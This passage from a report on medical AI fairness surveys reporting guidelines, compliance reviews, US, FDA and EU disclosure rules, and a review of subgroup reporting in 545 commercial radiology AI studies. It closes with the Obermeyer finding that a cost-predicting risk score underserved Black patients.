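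### What the other guidelines cover

Researchers may follow different guidelines depending on the kind of study. STARD-AI is for studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses a condition, and it covers much imaging AI. The EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025) dates it to September 2025. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, a guide for dental radiologists, describes STARD-AI's main additions.

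*Performance of Commercial Deep Learning-Based Radiation Dose Optimization Software in Pediatric Radiology* sets out criteria from the 2024 update of the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM), including the source of the data, the rules for including patients and the origin of the reference standard. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for sonographers, summarises the 14 items that CONSORT-AI adds to the standard checklist for randomised trials.

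Reviewers use PROBAST+AI, by contrast, to judge whether the design of a prediction study is likely to have distorted its results. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that applied the tool, reports that it has 34 questions, 16 about building a model and 18 about testing it. An answer of "no" to a question about testing signals a high risk of bias. *Machine learning-based mortality risk prediction models* describes PROBAST+AI's new fairness criteria.

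STANDING Together is a set of 29 recommendations about health datasets. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to it.

| Guideline | Who uses it | What it covers that bears on demographic groups |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI (2025) | Authors of diagnostic accuracy studies | Fairness, along with the origin and annotation of the data |
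| CLAIM (2024 update) | Authors of imaging AI studies | Patients' characteristics in each part of the data, such as the training and test sets |
| CONSORT-AI | Authors of randomised trials of AI | Analysis of the system's errors, which authors can break down by group |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Reviewers of prediction studies | Algorithmic bias, and whether the data represent the intended patients |
| STANDING Together (2024) | People who create datasets or use them to build and test AI | Which groups are in the data, which are missing, and which are at risk from the AI |

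The largest gap in item 23a is the choice of groups, which STANDING Together addresses. Alderman and colleagues recommend that researchers identify "contextualised groups of interest" in advance, meaning groups with known or suspected differences in health outcomes that relate to the AI's intended use. They suggest using published research and consulting clinical experts and people with experience of the condition to identify these groups. A group can combine several attributes, such as age and gender, so the pneumonia team might have named Black women over 70. If the data contain too few people from a chosen group, researchers should say so, explain why and plan for the consequences. The recommendations also cover the share of people recorded as "unknown" or "other".

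Under the CLAIM criterion in the table, authors give only a demographic description, which helps readers spot a group that is missing from training.

### How often researchers comply

Reviewers have begun to score published studies against TRIPOD+AI, and scores are poor on the items about demographic groups. Most of the studies predate the checklist, so the low scores are better evidence of ordinary reporting practice than of authors ignoring its instructions.

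In *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026) scored 22 machine learning studies from the pandemic, which met 28.4% of the applicable items on average. None met item 23a, but some could still have published a subgroup breakdown, because a study earned the point only if it met every element of the item. In explaining the zero, the reviewers mention a different element, the stability of the model's performance.

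None of the 22 machine learning studies met item 25, whereas 30 of 31 conventional regression studies, which the reviewers scored against the 2015 checklist, met the corresponding item. Both versions cover the overall interpretation of the results, but only the new one mentions fairness. At least some of the machine learning teams almost certainly interpreted their results, so the most likely explanation is that none of them discussed fairness. As in other fields, demographic description was better, with 14 of the 22 studies (64%) meeting item 20b.

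Other reviews scored the fairness items separately:

- For item 14, *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* examined nine studies of software that reads breast cancer pathology reports. One fully described its approach to fairness and six did not mention it. The fit with TRIPOD+AI is loose, since Collins and colleagues had predictive models in mind and not chatbots' underlying technology.
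- For item 3c, *Machine learning-based prediction model for postpartum stress urinary incontinence risk* found that none of seven studies described health inequalities, though together they met 58.9% of the checklist.
- For model updating of any kind, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* found reports in four of 28 studies (14%). Most studies probably had no update to report.

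These samples are small, and some reviewers apply the checklist more strictly than others, so percentages from different reviews do not compare well. Overall scores are also a poor guide to subgroup reporting. A study could omit all 12 fairness-related entries and still score 77% by meeting the other 40. No study in the review of sexual health models scored above 73%.

Imaging studies scored against CLAIM show a similar pattern. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* reviewed studies of AI that reads dental X-rays and found that they met 73.3% of the criteria on average, but none gave patients' demographic and clinical characteristics for each part of the data. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the test set included anyone from a given group, let alone how the model performed on them.

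### Whether publication or journal endorsement helps

Publishing a guideline seems to change little by itself, at least at first. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* compared 214 abstracts on AI in orthopaedic surgery from before the checklist's release with 308 from the 18 months after it. The share that gave both the number of participants and the number of outcome events rose from 33% to 40%, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.11). No abstract from either period met all four criteria the researchers checked, and few gave confidence intervals for performance. The abstract checklist has no subgroup item, so this study is only indirect evidence about subgroup reporting, but authors who leave out an overall confidence interval are unlikely to give one for each subgroup.

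CONSORT-AI has been available for longer than TRIPOD+AI, but *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* found no clearer progress in adherence to it. Across 74 trial reports, adherence did not differ by publication year on any item.

Collins and colleagues want journals to name TRIPOD+AI in their instructions to authors and enforce it during peer review. There is little good evidence that this works. Only four of the 53 COVID-19 studies, counting both kinds of model, appeared in journals that recommended TRIPOD, too few for a useful comparison. Researchers reported following TRIPOD in 16 of the 53 papers and supplied a completed checklist in seven. The JAMA Network's experience is somewhat encouraging. More articles explained how researchers had determined race after the editors published their guidance, but that rule is easy to check, and the comparison had no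 other journals as controls.

Collins and colleagues also recommend that authors submit a completed checklist giving the page or line where each item appears. For item 23a, this would quickly reveal a paper with no subgroup results. It would help less with a weak breakdown, because even the short pneumonia paragraph has a page number to enter.

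## Changing US rules on disclosing AI performance by group

Checklists such as TRIPOD+AI apply only to models that researchers write papers about. Hospitals get many of their predictive tools as features of their patient-record software, and journal editors never see those. From January 2025 the US government required makers of this software to disclose how they had tested each tool, including whether it was fair to different groups of patients. In October 2026 the government issued a rule withdrawing the requirement.

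### What software makers had to disclose

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Companies join voluntarily, but hospitals need certified software to take part in certain Medicare programmes. ONC's criteria affect most of American medicine, because nearly all acute care hospitals outside the federal system and about three quarters of office-based doctors use certified products (California Department of Justice, 2026).

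ONC released the disclosure rule, HTI-1, in December 2023 and gave companies until 31 December 2024 to comply. The rule covered software that learns patterns from training data and uses them to produce predictions, recommendations or similar output for someone making a decision. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023), a law firm's summary, notes that the definition did not depend on a tool's risk level or intended use. The rule could therefore cover both a sepsis alert and a program that predicts missed appointments.

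The company had to supply 31 "source attributes", also called a model card or nutrition label, for each predictive tool that came with the software. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) lists them. Many are basic facts, such as who paid for the tool and which patients it is meant for, and ten concern fairness or demographic groups.

| What the company had to disclose | Could it mark the information unavailable? |
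|---|---|
| Whether the tool uses race, ethnicity, sex, date of birth or certain other personal data as inputs | No |
| How well the training data represent demographic groups | No |
| Its approach to making the output fair | No |
| Its approach to reducing bias | No |
| Fairness in test data from the same source as the training data | No |
| How well external data represent demographic groups | Yes |
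| Fairness in external data | Yes |
| How, and how often, it monitors fairness | No |
| Fairness in local data | Yes |
| How often it corrects the tool after finding a problem with validity or fairness | Yes |

Every company therefore had to supply one fairness result, based on data from the same source as the training data. If a model has learned patterns specific to one hospital system, testing it on more of that system's patients will not reveal the problem. External results would have been more useful to a hospital considering the tool, but they were optional in practice.

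The regulation also did not define "fairness" or specify a measure or groups to compare, which gave companies even more freedom than item 23a of TRIPOD+AI gives authors. The maker of the invented pneumonia model could have reported only the nearly equal AUCs and omitted the gap in sensitivity. The description of the training data had to cover only the personal data that the model used as inputs, so a company whose model did not use race as an input could arguably leave race out.

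The software had to show the information to "a limited set of identified users" at each customer, so a researcher could not collect the cards of 50 sepsis models and compare them. If a hospital added a tool from another supplier, the record software only had to provide fields where the hospital could enter the attributes itself.

Besides disclosure, HTI-1 required companies to analyse the risks of each tool they supplied in eight areas, including fairness, and to take steps to reduce those risks.

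### How the government withdrew the requirement

On 29 December 2025, less than a year after companies had to comply, ASTP/ONC (2025), now ONC, proposed to remove all the source attributes and the risk management requirement. The proposal, HTI-5, was a much wider deregulation that would have cut 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule, released on 26 October 2026, cuts only 14 and revises seven. The final rule still removes the model cards in full.

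The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a Government Accountability Office report to Congress, gives the rule's effective date as 28 December 2026, with three of its amendments following on 1 January 2027. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the AI requirements end on 28 December, so companies remain formally bound by them until then.

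The government's first reason was political. HTI-1 had cited two of President Biden's executive orders, one on racial equity and one on AI, and President Trump revoked both on his first day back in office. He also ordered agencies to review their actions under the AI order. ASTP/ONC concedes that the link to the AI order is loose, because it proposed the disclosures more than six months before Biden signed that order, but it considers their aims the same. The California Department of Justice replies, citing court rulings, that an agency carrying out a president's wishes must still justify its decision on the merits.

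The other reasons concern whether the disclosures worked:

- Software companies had reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information during care.
- ASTP/ONC had found "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, entered or changed a single attribute, or that the disclosures had led a hospital to drop a deficient algorithm or test one on its own patients.
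- HTI-1's benefits had not appeared. The office had estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis models alone, on the theory that hospitals would choose more accurate tools once they could compare them.
- Technology companies outside the certification programme were selling similar tools without having to disclose anything.
- The work was expensive and discouraged innovation.

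According to Nonalgorithmic, the office added in the final rule that the safety of algorithms falls under the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

The cost of the model cards is hard to estimate. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports savings of $1.55 billion, the present value of about $108 million a year in perpetuity. That total covers all 21 criteria that the rule removed or revised, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

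### The dispute over whether anyone used the disclosures

The case for removal depends heavily on the claim that nobody read the cards. As late as December 2024, ONC hoped people would read them. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to tell their managers and software suppliers, "show me the source attributes!" A year later, ONC concluded that it had been wrong about the value of the information.

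The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The statement about clinicians' time came from a letter by the EHR Association, which represents the companies that had to produce the cards and so had an interest in the conclusion. The companies may well be right, since a nurse on a night shift seems unlikely to look up a sepsis model's training data. The EHR Association (2026) has since welcomed the final rule, without mentioning model cards.

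The lack of public evidence proves less than it seems to, because the decision-support criterion didn't require companies to count how often anyone opened the attributes, and outsiders couldn't see the attributes themselves. To produce the evidence that ASTP/ONC was looking for, a hospital would have had to read the attributes, reject or replace a tool because of them, and publish an account, all within 12 months. The estimated savings on sepsis would have taken even longer to appear, because a hospital has to change its model before its patients can benefit.

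Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the office was looking for the wrong readers, because the people who use the cards are a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. These teams need the information when they choose a tool, and again months later when they compare its performance with what the supplier promised. A purchasing team might open a card twice in three years and still base a large decision on it, so counting views at the bedside would miss the main use. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency in its final rule but still removed the requirement.

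California's letter offers the most detailed evidence of demand. In August 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began an inquiry into how hospitals check commercial decision tools for racial bias. Many hospitals replied that they relied on the supplier's assurance that a tool was unbiased. They generally couldn't see how the supplier had built it, because suppliers treated the details as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but reported no check on whether this reduced bias. The inquiry is good evidence that hospitals lacked this information, but it began more than two years before the cards existed, so it can't show what hospitals did with them.

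The letter also cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important, and support was particularly high for testing bias and fairness across demographic groups. People who join a coalition on responsible AI are likely to give that answer. Stronger evidence is that 36 health systems have used the coalition's model cards, though the law did not require it. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that HHS officials said in June 2026 that the healthcare sector wanted the department's help in evaluating AI tools.

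ASTP/ONC has no evidence that people used the cards. California has evidence that people wanted something like them, but neither side measured use. Access logs from a few dozen hospitals, broken down by job title, would have helped a lot to settle the question.

A disclosure rule can also help even if nobody reads the disclosures. A company that has to report a fairness result must first run a fairness test, and it may fix any problems it finds before customers see the model card. Nobody has shown that this happened under HTI-1, but the government's argument about clinicians' time doesn't address this possible benefit.

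If a card gives one undefined fairness figure from the company's own data, a purchasing team has little reason to consult it. This supports the government's view that the benefits were small, but it equally supports California's proposal to revise the cards and make them more useful. A required table of sensitivity, specificity and case counts for each group would have been a fairer test of whether hospitals use subgroup breakdowns, but the US government never required one.

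ASTP/ONC's point about uneven oversight is stronger. A hospital could buy a sepsis model from a start-up outside the certification programme and receive no model card, while established electronic health record companies bear the cost of producing them. The office admits it lacks the authority to treat all such tools alike. California answers that certified products are so widespread that the standard influences the whole market. That is plausible, but it doesn't help a company that loses a sale to an unregulated competitor.

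### What the nondiscrimination rule covers

The nondiscrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, applies to hospitals and other health programmes that receive federal money. They may not discriminate against patients through the decision tools they use. They must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

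The nondiscrimination rule applies to the hospital, but not to the company that built the tool and has the test data, unless that company also receives federal health funding. Model cards gave hospitals a list of the inputs for each tool that came with their record software, and ONC promoted this use of the cards in 2024. California argues that removing the cards makes the rule much harder to follow. This is a serious objection because the government cites the same rule as a reason the cards are unnecessary.

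The duty to investigate also depends on a model's inputs, not on its results for each subgroup. If the pneumonia model uses age and blood tests but not race, the hospital has to identify it as a tool that uses age. The hospital has no specific duty to check whether the model misses more Black patients than white ones, although the general ban on discrimination still applies. The heart-scan software, which received only images, is a real example of the same problem.

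Hospitals can ask for the information themselves. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and asking for them again with every update. It also notes that hospitals are now responsible for monitoring tools after installation. A large hospital group can probably insist on such contract terms, but a small rural hospital with one record supplier and no data scientists will find it harder.

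### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA reviews medical devices, but many of the tools that HTI-1 covered are not legally devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes administrative software, such as scheduling tools, and some decision support that lets health professionals independently review the basis of each recommendation. Scheduling tools can still treat groups unequally. California's letter describes a model at the University of California San Francisco that predicted which patients would miss appointments so that clinics could double-book their slots. The model double-booked poor and marginalised patients more often than others.

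Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the decision-support exclusion. Withdrawing HTI-1 therefore affects clinical prediction models more than imaging AI, which generally still has to go through FDA review.

For the devices it reviews, FDA has gone further on subgroup breakdowns than ONC did. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers report performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, clinical site and imaging or data-collection equipment. It also recommends that they give confidence intervals and repeat the analysis at every operating point, meaning every threshold at which the device can run.

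The last recommendation matters because a gap can be large at one threshold and small at another. In the 1,000-patient example, sensitivity was 42 points lower in women. Suppose the device also has a setting with a lower threshold, at which it flags 38 of the 40 women and 59 of the 60 men with the condition, for sensitivities of 95% and 98%. If the manufacturer reported only this setting, the device would appear to work about equally well in women and men.

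Breakdowns by site and equipment can help a manufacturer trace a gap between groups to a hospital or a scanner. The draft also includes an example model card for manufacturers to copy, so one part of HHS is recommending model cards while another removes them.

Almost two years later, the guidance is still a draft, with "Not for Implementation" on every page. The FDA lists finalising it among its top priorities for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

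Even the final version will be nonbinding. In FDA guidance, "should" means that the agency suggests or recommends something, and a manufacturer may take another approach if it satisfies the law. If a company submits software for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays without results by race, for example, the FDA can't refuse the product merely because the company departed from the guidance. The company must still meet the legal standard, which for most AI devices means showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A reviewer who doubts that the evidence is sufficient can ask for more, and the company must then supply results by race or explain why it needn't. Most companies would rather include the analysis at the start than risk a delay of months.

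This pressure varies with the reviewer and the product. The existing device used for comparison may contain no AI and may have reached the market without subgroup results. Equivalence to such a device is little evidence that the new one works as well in women as in men. Even when a company submits results by group, the public may never see them, because the FDA publishes a summary of the submission, and reviews of those summaries have found few such results.

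Finalising the guidance would make it the agency's official position, giving reviewers a stronger basis for their questions and companies a clearer idea of what to prepare. Only a regulation or statute could require every manufacturer to report performance by group.

### The European Union's requirement

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give their customers instructions for use that state the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for the specific people or groups on whom it is meant to be used. Most AI that counts as a medical device and needs an outside body's approval is high-risk under the Act. Hospitals would receive the information, as under HTI-1, but providers would have considerable room to decide which groups to report. The Act originally applied these obligations to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but EU lawmakers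 agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 August 2028.

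## What 545 validation studies of commercial radiology AI reported

Hospitals cannot see most of what companies send to regulators, but they can read the published studies of the companies' products. Walston and colleagues tried to collect every published study of radiology AI on the market. Only 77 of 545 studies (14%) reported both results by sex, age, or race and ethnicity and the number of patients in those groups.

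### What counted as reporting

Walston and colleagues searched PubMed and the Health AI Register, an independent database of AI products with the CE mark needed for sale in the European Union, for papers published from the start of 2010 to 29 November 2024. They included studies that tested a commercial product on an external set of patients and compared its output numerically with a standard, for example by reporting sensitivity. They excluded studies of cost or workflow and studies that used a product only as a measuring tool.

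The final set included 545 studies of 252 products from 142 companies. Of these, 306 came from the register and 239 from PubMed. The share reporting performance by demographic subgroup was almost the same in both (16% and 15%), so the choice of database probably had little effect on this result.

A study counted as describing its patients if it gave the number in at least two groups, such as 300 women and 200 men. An average age did not count. A study counted as giving performance by group if it reported a figure such as sensitivity for at least two groups, even without a confidence interval, an interaction test or a minimum number of patients. In the supplementary table by Walston and colleagues, an abdominal MRI study with eight patients met this standard for both sex and age, and so counts as much as a mammography study of 55,581 women that gave results by age. The number of studies with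 a breakdown that a hospital could use is therefore probably well below 77.

### The counts

Of the 545 studies, 392 (72%) described their patients by at least one of the three attributes, and 83 (15%) reported performance by group. Of those 83, 77 also reported how many patients were in the groups they compared. These percentages differ a good deal by attribute.

| Attribute | Studies where it applies | Gave patient counts | Gave performance | Gave both |
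|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 453 | 366 (81%) | 62 (14%) | 59 (13%) |
| Age | 545 | 79 (14%) | 67 (12%) | 40 (7%) |
| Race or ethnicity | 545 | 45 (8%) | 9 (2%) | 8 (1%) |

The denominator for sex is smaller because 92 studies concerned organs such as the breast or prostate, for which comparing women and men makes no sense. For age, 27 studies gave results for younger and older patients without giving the number in each group. Without those numbers, readers cannot tell whether a difference between the groups is more than chance, or properly pool the results with those of other studies. For race, 12 of the 45 studies with counts reported that most of their patients belonged to a single group.

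The type of image also made a difference.

| Type of image | Studies | Described patients | Gave performance by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 79 | 66 (84%) | 24 (30%) |
| Bone X-ray | 63 | 53 (84%) | 19 (30%) |
| Mammography | 62 | 21 (34%) | 10 (16%) |
| CT | 215 | 170 (79%) | 21 (10%) |
| MRI | 90 | 62 (69%) | 7 (8%) |
| Ultrasound | 27 | 15 (56%) | 2 (7%) |
| PET and others | 9 | 5 (56%) | 0 |

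X-ray studies reported results by demographic subgroup about three times as often as CT studies. One likely reason is sample size, since X-rays are cheap and common enough for researchers to collect thousands. A low share of mammography studies described their patients' demographics, partly because nearly all the patients were women. Reporting sex therefore did not count, and a study qualified only if it gave age bands or race.

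The 77 studies that gave a breakdown with patient numbers cover 52 products. A hospital considering any of the other 200 would find no such breakdown in this literature. More than half of the products (135) had only one study each, while 34 studies tested the chest X-ray reader Lunit Insight CXR. Of those 34, 16 gave performance by group, which is nearly a fifth of all studies that did so. Of the other 511 studies, 13% gave performance by group.

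### Whether reporting has improved

Walston and colleagues tested whether newer studies were more likely to report performance by group. The odds of reporting it (the number of studies that did divided by the number that did not) rose by an estimated 3.9% with each year of publication, an odds ratio of 1.039. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.959 to 1.127, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 4% a year to a rise of nearly 13%.

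If 15% of studies gave results by group in some year, the interval implies a share of about 12.5% to 24% five years later. Walston and colleagues write that such reporting "has not become more common", and the press release for the review, Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026), repeats the claim. The test doesn't support anything that firm, because the data cannot exclude a rise from 15% to 24%, which would be a real improvement. Assuming a steady trend, the data can exclude rapid progress, such as a doubling of the odds every five years, which would require an odds ratio of about 1.15 a year, outside the interval.

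Studies became more likely to describe their patients, with the odds rising about 6.5% a year (p = 0.03). The clearest rise was in reporting patient counts by age. The estimated trends in reporting counts and results by race and ethnicity were slightly downward, but only nine studies in 15 years gave results by race, far too few to establish a trend in either direction.

The search also ended too early to test the newest guidance, TRIPOD+AI. It came out in April 2024, and few papers published by the November cut-off could have followed it. *Reporting of fairness and equity in regulator-cleared commercial AI*, a 2026 review of products that read CT scans of stroke patients, includes later studies. It covers only 13 studies, and a second reviewer has not yet checked its ratings of study quality, but its counts are simple and agree with its study-by-study table. Eleven of the 13 studies described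 their patients. One reported performance by sex, age and race. None of the five studies published in 2025 or 2026 reported performance by any of the three.

### Company money and company authors

Manufacturers might avoid publishing performance gaps between demographic groups, so Walston and colleagues tested whether manufacturer-sponsored studies were less likely to give results by group. Manufacturers had sponsored 78 of the 458 studies that gave details of their funding. Adjusted for year of publication, the odds ratio for giving results by group was 1.010 for sponsored studies compared with the others, with an interval from 0.492 to 1.92. If 15% of the other studies gave such results, the share among sponsored studies could be between 8% and 25%.

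In 269 studies, authors had direct ties to the manufacturer, such as a job, shares or payments. These studies gave breakdowns somewhat less often, but chance could explain the difference (odds ratio 0.736, 0.437 to 1.23). With 15% again as the comparison, that range corresponds to 7% to 18% of studies giving breakdowns. The data do not show that company involvement suppresses breakdowns, but they are consistent with an effect that would halve the share. Neither test could detect the simplest way to hide a bad result, which is to leave the study unpublished.

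Walston and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the review. One author designed and carried out the work, which may have affected which studies it included. The team struggled to find studies because PubMed's subject headings do not separate commercial products from research prototypes, and some studies are probably missing. The review also does not weight products by how widely hospitals use them.

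### Official documents in Japan

Regulators and manufacturers also publish official documents on each product, and these could in principle fill the gap. In Japan, approved devices come with a package insert, a legally required document that tells doctors what the product does and how to use it. Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, read the inserts of all 20 AI radiology products that the national regulator had approved by the end of 2024. (Four of the five people behind the review of 545 studies also worked on this one.)

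No insert gave performance by age, sex or ethnicity. Sixteen of the 20 gave the number of cases but did not describe the patients. The few that gave more detail mostly named a country, such as Japan or Taiwan.

Companies did break their results down in other ways. Three inserts gave performance by make of scanner. One lung-nodule detector found 65% of nodules on GE machines and 69% on Siemens and Canon machines, but raised 2.9 false alarms per patient on Siemens scans and 1.3 on Canon scans. In tests where doctors read images with and without the software, inserts commonly compared specialists with less experienced readers. These companies evidently knew how to do subgroup analyses, but they reported them by scanner and by reader experience, not by patient characteristics.

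Some of the test sets were too small to support much more subgroup reporting. One insert describes a test set of 36 cases, 28 of them abnormal, so an even split by sex would leave 14 abnormal cases in each group. Kikuchi and colleagues note that fuller data may exist in the regulator's review reports or in journals. They did not examine those sources or the products that private certification bodies approve.

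### Official documents in the United States

The FDA publishes summaries of the evidence behind its decisions on AI devices. Several teams have read these summaries and reported different figures because they counted different things.

The most recent census, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), runs to December 2025, but its subgroup figures come from registered clinical trials, which only 34 devices had. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covered every AI device authorised in 2024 and counted descriptions of patients.

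Two reviews cover earlier periods. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) runs to August 2024 and does not clearly separate descriptions from results. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) stops in July 2023, but it counts how many devices had performance reported by demographic group, the most relevant figure here.

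| Review | What it examined | What it counted | Sex | Age | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 34 registered trials | Any subgroup analysis | 5 (15%) | 4 (12%) | 3 (9%) |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168 devices authorised in 2024 | Description of patients | 73 (43%) | Not given | 26 (15%) |
| Windecker and colleagues | 505 devices with a clinical study | Subgroup information of either kind | 145 (29%) | 117 (23%) | Not given |
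| Lin and colleagues | 691 devices authorised by July 2023 | Performance by group | 49 (7%) | 37 (5%) | 17 (2%) |

Lin and colleagues examined 691 devices and found that the summaries of 60 (9%) reported performance for any demographic subgroup. The share rose from 2.5% among devices authorised before 2021 to 19.3% among those authorised from 2021 onwards, roughly a ninefold increase in the odds. For journal studies, the upper end of the interval corresponds to only a threefold increase in ten years.

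Reporting may really have changed differently in FDA summaries and journal articles. An FDA reviewer can hold up a company's product if information is missing, while a journal editor may never ask for it. The FDA also recommended more transparency and monitoring of bias in 2021, which is why Lin and colleagues compared devices from before and after that year. This comparison cannot show that the recommendations caused the improvement in summaries. The uneven change suggests they may have contributed, though, since the share of summaries reporting the results of a safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%.

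Even after the rise, four in five summaries had no results by group. The three reviews of summaries cover only devices authorised before the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, so they cannot show its effect.

A company may have analyzed performance by group even if the public summary doesn't report it. Lui and Wang (2026) stress in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* that only part of a submission becomes public, for legal and confidentiality reasons, so FDA reviewers may have seen results by group that outsiders can't see. A gap in the summary is therefore not enough to accuse the agency of negligence, but a hospital still has to make its decision from the public part.

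AuntMinnie's *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's AI technology* describes a search of summaries and journal articles for 24 dementia products. For 12 of them, the researchers found no information about the training or test data in either source.

### Why the breakdowns are missing

One explanation is that researchers lack the data. Patients may decline to give their race, hospitals may not record it, and privacy rules may keep it out of the files researchers receive. In Japan, according to Kikuchi and colleagues, companies need specialist knowledge of data laws to develop and validate AI on patients' records.

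Missing records probably explain many of the missing results by race and ethnicity, since 500 of the 545 studies gave no counts. They don't explain the missing results by sex, because in 366 studies the researchers knew how many women and men they had tested, and 307 of those studies gave no results for the two sexes. Privacy is hardly an obstacle to reporting results by sex, because a sensitivity for 400 women identifies nobody, though it might be one for very small groups, such as the only Black patient over 90 at a named hospital. Studies with counts by race gave results by race about as rarely (18%) as studies with counts by sex gave results by sex (16%). Better records alone would therefore produce more demographic tables but not many more results by subgroup.

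Small numbers are a better reason for reporting patient demographics without performance by subgroup. *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis* compared a model's performance across racial groups on three image datasets but not on a fourth, used to detect an eye disease, because fewer than 3.7% of its patients were Black. Many product studies also have too few patients in some groups. Even for sex, where the groups are usually closer in size, Walston and colleagues estimate that two thirds of the datasets used to test tuberculosis software are too small for a comparison. But if studies leave small groups out, nobody can use those groups' results later. Ten studies with 12 Black patients each would be worth pooling if all ten reported their counts.

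Weak incentives probably explain much of the rest. Most of the 545 studies aimed to measure overall performance, and authors tend to omit what seems irrelevant to their question. Walston and colleagues add that leading journals favor novel work, so a careful test of a product already used in hundreds of hospitals often ends up in an open-access journal that charges the authors a high fee. Regulators do not require companies to publish their evidence in a journal.

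Abulibdeh and colleagues also describe how investors value a start-up largely by whether the FDA has cleared its product, and how insurers' payments do not depend on evidence that patients benefit. Most devices reach the market by showing equivalence to an older one, so an analysis missing for one generation of products can also be missing for the next. Windecker and colleagues found that 218 of 903 FDA summaries stated that there had been no clinical performance study, so those devices had no clinical results to break down by subgroup. These explanations are plausible, but Abulibdeh and colleagues did not try to measure how much each barrier contributes.

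For hospitals without demographic records, Walston and colleagues suggest a second test on a benchmark, a shared set of images from patients whose sex, age and race are known. A performance gap between groups on the benchmark would point to a weakness in the product. However, a company may have trained its model on the same public images, which would make the product look better than it is.

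## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Researchers can report results by group, with thousands of patients in each, and still miss serious unfairness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in *Science* in October 2019, examined a commercial score that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted future medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

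### How the score chose patients

Many US health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide which patients need them most. The risk score used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending the following year. The inputs also included age and sex, but not race.

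At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th case by case. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year.

The main sample, from 2013 to 2015, consisted of 6,079 insured patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white and no other race. The researchers knew what the score's maker had trained it to predict, and they could link its inputs and predictions to the patients' medical records. Outsiders rarely get such access to a commercial product.

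### Two breakdowns of one score

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The first two rows show that the score was well calibrated for cost. Black patients cost 3% to 4% more than white patients with similar scores, so if anything the score slightly underestimated their costs. The third row shows chronic illness instead of cost. At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Their blood pressure and blood sugar were also higher at any given score.

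The two results are compatible because less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year. They had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty making care harder to get, discrimination, and mistrust of the health system.

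The error therefore arose before anyone trained a model. The programme was for the patients with the greatest need, but insurance claims record costs, not need. Since sick people cost more on average, cost looked like a reasonable substitute. The model learned to predict cost accurately in both groups, but Black and white patients with the same predicted cost were not equally ill, so a single threshold required Black patients to be sicker before they qualified.

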